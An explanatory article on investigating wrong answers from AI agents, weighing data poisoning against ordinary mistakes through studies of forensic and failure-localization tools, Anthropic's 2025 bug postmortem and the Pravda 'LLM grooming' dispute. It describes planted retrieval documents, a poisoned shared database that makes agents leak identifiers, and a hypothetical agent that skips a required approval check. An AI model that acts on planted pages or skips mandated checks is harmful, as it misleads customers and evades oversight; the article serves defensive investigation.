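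Training is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned AgentLocate on half of the same benchmark, so it was trained on similar tasks, logs and teams of agents. They ran the official versions of the forensic tools and report no such training for them. Before fine-tuning, AgentLocate's judge identified the right agent in 16 of the 42 runs, three more than RAGForensics. The evaluators' feedback and the fine-tuning added another 13 runs, bringing AgentLocate's lead to 16. In step-by-step mode, the judge without fine-tuning found the exact step in seven runs and RAGForensics in eight.

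A fairer comparison would also fine-tune the language model that RAGForensics uses to judge documents. If it still scored about 30%, the evidence for a mismatch would be much stronger.

How Xia and colleagues adapted the tools could matter just as much. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin return a set of suspect documents, whereas Who&When requires one agent and one step. The obvious approach is to treat each message as a document. In the kettle run, the policy agent's report, the checker's approval and the writer's reply all support "90 days", so RAGForensics could flag all three. Choosing the earliest flagged message would correctly give step 4, but choosing the one that states the wrong answer most directly would give the writer, who made no mistake. Xia and colleagues don't say which rule they used, how they turned steps into documents, or what working step by step means for a tool that searches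 a database.

Two other results show how much such details can change the scores. By the paper's description, WhichAgent does nearly the same thing as AgentLocate's judge without fine-tuning, since both ask a language model to find the mistake using procedures from Who&When. In step-by-step mode, however, the judge named the right agent in 16 runs and WhichAgent in three. This unexplained 13-run gap is almost as large as AgentLocate's lead over RAGForensics. AgenTracer found the exact step in 11.90% of the runs, while its developers had reported 37.3% for the algorithm-generated part of Who&When. The test sets and models differ, but the low scores for rival methods may partly reflect how Xia and colleagues set them up.

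The choice of language model also favoured AgentLocate. The paper reports the forensic comparison only for Qwen2.5-7B, the model with which AgentLocate had its largest lead over the original Who&When methods. With Mistral-7B and the whole log, AgentLocate named the right agent in 21 runs and WhichAgent did so in 20.

AgentLocate, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin share two authors, Minghong Fang and Zhuqing Liu. Fang and Liu know the forensic tools well, so they are less likely to have made a careless mistake in running them. But the comparison isn't independent, and an outside team would need to repeat it and fully describe how they adapted each tool.

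### Tests in the other direction

If the two problems differ, localization methods should also do badly on poisoned runs. Xia and colleagues didn't try this, but *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), published two months before their paper, reports a related test. In its simulated attack, somebody uploads a document disguised as a company policy to a database shared by three agents. The document leads the agents to put customer or patient identifiers in reports that shouldn't contain them.

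Ahad and colleagues adapted the three original Who&When methods to determine whether the cause of 64 of these failures lay in the memory or the model, rather than which step had gone wrong. The method that reads the whole log attributed 32 failures to the memory and 32 to the model. The halving method attributed all 64 to the model, and the step-by-step method labeled all 64 ambiguous.

Ahad and colleagues compare these results with the 53.5% that the best original method scored on ordinary failures, and calculate a tiny probability that the halving method's score of zero was due to chance. But the 53.5% measures how often the original method named the responsible agent, which is a different question, so the calculation means little. The experiment does show that a model given a log can produce a confident but wrong answer about which part of the system was at fault, but not whether the same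 methods could have found the step at which the planted document entered the run.

In the same paper, RAGForensics failed on real poisoning, which makes Xia and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret. It found none of the planted documents in 25 attack scenarios, because they read like genuine policies. Deleting documents one at a time and rerunning the agents identified the right one in 21 of the 24 scenarios where the harm could be reproduced, and raised no false alarms in 14 scenarios without an attack. RAGForensics's failure on Who&When therefore doesn't show that ordinary failures are a different kind of problem. In these scenarios, success depended more on whether a method read the documents or reran the system.

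Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, argue the opposite of Xia and colleagues, that methods for diagnosing failures are not enough to investigate an attack. A localization method might identify the agent or the faulty state, but the investigator also needs to know where in the program the malicious content entered. In one of their cases, a research assistant produced a false report. From its log, the analyst could rule out hallucination and manipulated web pages, which left a poisoned knowledge base as the explanation. But the log didn't record which function had loaded the poisoned file, and even after the analyst had used the log to narrow the search, 1,518 candidates remained in the code.

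Origin, a tool by Cai and colleagues that is unrelated to RAGOrigin, links an agent's activities, such as retrieving from a knowledge base, to the code that carries them out. Analysts using it found the right function call in all eight of the paper's incidents. This supports the idea that the two kinds of investigation need to produce different things. Localization can still be useful after an attack, since the analysts began by using the log to find the activity that had gone wrong.

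In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published the closest later test of the same method on both attacked and unattacked runs. They tested two simple methods for finding what led to an agent's action. One removes each earlier part of the record in turn and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The other reveals the record part by part and measures how much more likely each new part makes the action. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

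| Method | Unsafe actions | Actions that served the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one part at a time | 54.1% | 37.2% |
| Revealing the record in order | 34.1% | 62.1% |

Unsafe actions were easier to trace with one method and harder with the other, so attacks don't seem to be easier to trace in general. In 117 of the 409 runs that served the user's task, the cause came immediately before the action and both methods were always right, but the pattern is the same without those runs. However, the actions that served the user's task were successes, so the experiment doesn't test whether either method can find a mistake.

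As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated Xia and colleagues' comparison or tested whether localization methods can find the faulty step in poisoned runs. In their comparison, two forensic tools, adapted in a way the paper doesn't describe, were no use for locating mistakes in 42 short runs. This is only weak evidence that tracing poisoning and locating ordinary mistakes are different problems, because training and adaptation could account for most of the gap. The misread refund page is a better reason to think they differ, since a search for a bad document can't succeed when every document is correct.

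An experiment could separate these explanations using two sets of failed runs, one where an agent misreads a correct page and one where it accurately reports a false page. Researchers would give forensic and localization methods the same training, then test whether each can identify the faulty step and any faulty document. If the gap comes from the problem itself, the trained forensic methods should find the false pages but still miss the misreadings. If it comes from the training, most of it should disappear.

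## Mixed and disputed cases, and how to investigate them

Suppose the shop adds a rule that the policy agent must check every page against a list of approved pages before quoting it. An attacker plants a page that gives customers 90 days for refunds. The search returns that page first, the agent skips the check, and the customer with the 60-day-old kettle is told that it qualifies. If the agent had checked, it would have rejected the page and used the genuine one below it.

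The shop can rerun the request with each cause present or absent:

| | Agent skips the check | Agent makes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page in the database | "90 days" (wrong) | "30 days" |
| Planted page removed | "30 days" | "30 days" |

In some mixed cases, an AI system gives a wrong answer only when a page is poisoned and the system skips a check. A forensic tool that flags the page and a localization method that identifies the skipped check are then both right.

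The two diagnoses call for different repairs. Removing the page protects everyone who might read it, including staff who search the database themselves, but the agent will still rely on the next planted page. Enforcing the check in ordinary code, which the agent can't skip, stops later planted pages from affecting this agent's customers. However, other systems can still read the original page, and the attacker still has the account that added it. An investigator who stops at the first change that works will probably make only one of these repairs.

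Either of two causes can also be enough to produce the error on its own. Suppose there is no approval check, and the agent habitually confuses the two limits on the genuine page. If we only remove the planted page, the agent misreads the genuine one, and if we only teach it to read carefully, it accurately reports the planted page. Fixing the answer takes both changes, as with the misread prices of the kettle and the toaster.

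### How an error spreads between searches

To answer harder questions, agents search several times, and each search depends on earlier results. In *When Failures Propagate* (August 2026), Pothuru, Setty and Vidra inserted faults into such runs to trace their effects. Their list of retrieval failures includes outdated evidence and a wrong fact in an otherwise relevant document. They had accidents in mind, such as a stale fact or an error in extracting text. But a refund page planted by an attacker is also a relevant document with a wrong fact, so "retrieval failure at the second search" could correctly describe an attack.

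The researchers started from runs in which the agent had answered correctly. They altered the results of one search, kept everything before it, and let the agent continue from there. In the first experiment, they removed the results, replaced them with irrelevant documents, or added a false or outdated claim. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, still answered correctly in 484 of 584 runs.

In the second experiment, they changed a single fact in the retrieved documents. These are the results for two models and two question sets:

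| Search with the altered fact | Runs | Right answer | Wrong answer containing the altered fact | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 311 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second | 168 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Third | 48 | 27% | 17% | 56% |

One question required the agent to work out that a man was born in Indonesia, that East Timor had set up a truth commission with Indonesia, and that East Timor's president was Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search. The agent eventually replied that the documents didn't give the president's name. The false name did not appear in its later searches or its answer.

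As in that case, the final answer did not contain the altered fact in 117 of the 177 failures. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin could miss the altered documents behind these failures, since both look for text that leads to the reported answer. An attacker who wants a particular answer would write more persuasive text than these automatic substitutions, so the share of such failures may be lower in real attacks. The altered wording also rarely appeared in the agent's later searches, turning up in only 19 of the 301 runs that had any.

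The agent recovered so often partly because the researchers altered only that run's copy of the documents. The database stayed clean, so a later search could find the correct fact. A planted page stays in the database and every search can return it, so recovery from real poisoning may be rarer. The low recovery rate after the third search may mean that the agent had fewer chances to correct itself. But that rate comes from only 48 runs on a different mix of questions, and in the first experiment the agent recovered from faults at the third search 82% of the time.

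Pothuru and colleagues also tested four ways of finding the altered search. The table shows how often each was right in the 51 failures where they had altered a fact in the second search.

| Method | Right search |
|---|---|
| Name the first search whose results lack the correct final answer | 0% |
| Ask a language model to read the record | 49% |
| Repeat one search on clean documents and keep the other results | 59% |
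| Repeat one search on clean documents and let the agent redo the rest | 14% |

The first method almost always identifies the first search as the cause, because early results seldom contain the final answer. The last method probably fails for a reason that also affects Shah's replays. It tests the first search first, and the agent then repeats the second search too, this time with clean results. The error disappears, so the method wrongly identifies the first search as the cause. The difference between the two best methods could be due to chance, and all four methods used the correct answer, which an investigator may not have.

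Pothuru and colleagues used the models' ordinary random settings but did not report control runs of the same cases with nothing altered, so some of the failures might have happened anyway.

### The complaints about Claude in 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Some suspected that the company had degraded the models deliberately. The software developer Willison (2025) noted on 9 September that Anthropic had addressed the accusations in a status update. The complaints raised the same question that suspected data poisoning would, which is whether somebody intended the bad answers.

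Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests the wrong way, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
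- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes made very unlikely words probable. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply.
- A change to the code that selects each word exposed a compiler fault, which could make the system discard the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause.

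A Thai greeting in an English reply could easily look like tampering to a user. The pattern of complaints was also confusing, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. With the compiler fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. A transcript would not reveal any of this, because it doesn't record which server or software version produced the answer.

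Anthropic was slow to find the bugs. Complaints began in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with a routine change made that day.

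This account comes from Anthropic, the company that users had accused. It is specific, and outsiders can check part of it, since Anthropic gave the compiler's developers code that reproduces the third bug. They can't check the reported shares of affected requests, or the statement that Anthropic never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The bugs explain the complaints well enough to remove the main reason for suspecting a deliberate change, but they don't rule one out.

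Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution, without waiting for a firm diagnosis.

### Pravda: planted pages or a lack of better ones

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by the news-rating company NewsGuard, concluded that the network was aimed at chatbots rather than people. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of 450 responses, and 56 responses linked to Pravda articles.

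Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave 13 prompts to four chatbots. Of the 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited Pravda. They blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search finds little except unreliable pages.

Much of the gap between 34% and 5% probably comes from the questions and the scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, and an answer that repeated a claim with a note of caution still counted as a failure. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) found that four chatbots produced propaganda in 7.2% of responses to neutral questions and 53.3% of responses to prompts that told them to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst. Of the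 12 wrong answers to neutral questions, 11 concerned the same claim, so the choice of claims also affects the failure rate.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test that supports the lower figures, with 6,000 questions about Ukraine and nearly 90,000 responses from five models. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it.

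How often chatbots repeat a claim doesn't show why they repeat it. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful planting would make Pravda appear in answers on a wide range of subjects. Instead, the citations came from narrow questions whose details matched Pravda stories. But a planted page is most likely to be used when few other pages cover the subject, so successful planting could produce the same pattern. They reply that Pravda republishes material indiscriminately and doesn't concentrate on neglected subjects. That is evidence that the network doesn't choose its targets carefully, but untargeted pages can still affect answers.

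The two explanations are compatible. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) treats data voids as gaps that hostile states can create and exploit. A false page and the lack of a reliable one can then jointly cause an error, as with the planted refund page and the skipped check. Either blocking the false page or publishing a reliable one might prevent the error.

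GDI also tried blocking the pages by excluding 191 sites from Claude's searches, and compared 34 pairs of answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the exclusion list and one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims, and 34 pairs are too few to detect a modest effect. Random variation also makes such tests harder. When GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had captured a particular village, the answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes.

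Some evidence fits neither explanation. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 responses from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain them. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile sources, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants select sources. The citations did not increase before the election, although that wouldn't rule out a campaign that runs steadily all year.

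All of this concerns pages that chatbots look up. Pravda may also have affected what models learn in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. But developers filter the archive first, so models may not have been trained on those articles. DFRLab got a large Meta model to reproduce an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but failed with articles from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. It couldn't usefully test the model for Pravda articles, because the model's training data ended before the network published most of its material.

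The best evidence of intent comes from documents rather than chatbot answers, and it concerns an organisation other than Pravda. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports on 73 leaked files from Moscow's Social Design Agency, which planned reference sites and fake think tanks to influence people and chatbots. Researchers infer Pravda's aim from its huge output and tiny readership. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often the plan works.

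### An order of investigation

The cases above suggest investigating a wrong answer by first protecting the evidence, then running experiments, starting with those that take less effort, and leaving questions about people until last.

**Preserving the records.** Almost any repair destroys evidence, so before changing anything the shop should copy the trajectory, the retrieved pages, the database with its edit history, the agent's memory and the access logs. The Claude case is a reason to record the server and the software version too. Once the shop has saved a copy of the page, it can withdraw the original from searches. If an intruder may still have access, the shop should also lock the account at once.

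**The first step is to rerun the request unchanged.** Every later test needs this baseline, since some errors disappear by chance. The shop should rerun the request about 20 times with the recorded pages, then some more with the live database. If only the recorded pages produce the error, somebody has probably changed the database since. Repeating a few runs on another server can help expose a fault like the first one at Anthropic.

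**Swapping in trusted documents** helps show whether the error came from a bad page or a bad decision. The shop should do this early because a bad page may be misleading other customers. It should replace all the retrieved pages at once, in case several contain the same false number. The replacements also need the same layout as the originals. If the trusted page leaves out the 90-day limit for exchanges, the system can't mistake it for the refund limit, and the shop will wrongly blame the original page for what was a misreading.

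**Correcting the suspect step.** The shop should restore the original pages, make the agent carry out the approval check, and then let it decide. This tests whether the check would have helped. The shop should not force the agent to report "30 days", because that would fix the result even if the agent had faithfully reported a false page. If neither this change nor the trusted pages work alone, the shop should try both together.

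If the error recurs even with trusted pages and no single step explains it, something in the customer's message may be triggering it. The shop can delete one phrase at a time from the message until the error stops, then add the suspect phrase to unrelated refund questions to see whether the error returns. This takes many reruns, so it is best done after ruling out simpler causes.

By now the shop knows which pages or training examples contributed to the failure, so it can trace their provenance and investigate only the people and accounts behind them. Doing this earlier risks casting suspicion on a colleague over a page that had no effect.

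The table lists what each result makes less likely and what it leaves open.

| Test | Result | Less likely | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun unchanged | The error keeps recurring | A chance error | Planted data, an outdated page, a habitual misreading, a software fault |
| | The error doesn't recur | A cause that acts every time | A rare mistake, a fault on one server |
| Trusted documents | The error disappears | A misreading or poisoned training data as the whole cause | A planted page, an honest mistake in a page, a skipped check as a joint cause |
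| | The error remains | The pages as the whole cause | A misreading, poisoned training data, an instruction in the customer's message |
| Corrected step | The error disappears | A cause that this correction can't affect | A planted page that the correct step would have caught |
| | The error remains | This step as the whole cause | A mistake elsewhere, a false page, poisoned training data |
| Other inputs | The error depends on one phrase | A fault that affects all refund questions | A backdoor, a natural trigger, a prompt injection |
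| | No phrase makes a difference | A trigger among the phrases tested | A backdoor with a different trigger |
| Provenance | The history looks normal | A clumsy intrusion | An insider, a stolen account, a false source copied in good faith |
| | The history looks suspicious | A routine update | A shared account, an automatic import, a forgotten security test |

Outsiders can rarely do all of this. People who study Pravda can rerun questions and sometimes block sites, but they can't inspect a company's training data or search logs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that almost a fifth of the chatbot responses it tested cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but said that limited access to data made it impossible to tell whether large-scale planting was happening.

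### What a wrong verdict costs

If the shop mistakes an accident for an attack, it may accuse an innocent employee or supplier. It may also delete genuine pages and leave the skipped check unrepaired because it thinks it has found the culprit. If it mistakes an attack for an accident, the attacker keeps the account and any other planted pages stay in use. Damage from poisoned training data can be expensive to undo. According to DFRLab, a company can block a bad site from a chatbot's searches, but the only fix for a model that has learned the material is a full retraining.

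How sure the shop needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let $p$ be the probability of an attack, $C_f$ the cost of acting when there was no attack, and $C_m$ the cost of failing to act when there was one. If a correct decision costs nothing, acting is cheaper on average when

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

Suppose that withdrawing a genuine page for a day costs £200 in staff time, while leaving a planted one in place costs £5,000 in wrong refunds. The shop should withdraw the page if the chance of an attack is above about 4%. A false accusation against an employee might cost £50,000, and failing to accuse a guilty one £10,000, so the threshold for an accusation is about 83%. When the shop knew only that an unfamiliar account had added the page at three in the morning, it put the chance of an attack at 45%, which was easily enough to justify withdrawing the page but far too low to justify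 accusing anyone.

Misjudging the cause can do similar harm in public disputes. Alyukov and colleagues warn that exaggerating foreign manipulation can reduce trust in reliable news, and that the people running Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets. But if developers assumed that nobody was planting anything, their chatbots would keep citing pages they could have blocked. Anthropic fixed the first bug a month after it appeared, and a company that dismissed such complaints as paranoia would take even longer.

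Most repairs can be made before anyone has established intent. The shop can withdraw the page, enforce the check and change the account's password on the first day, then take as long as it needs to find out who added the page and why.
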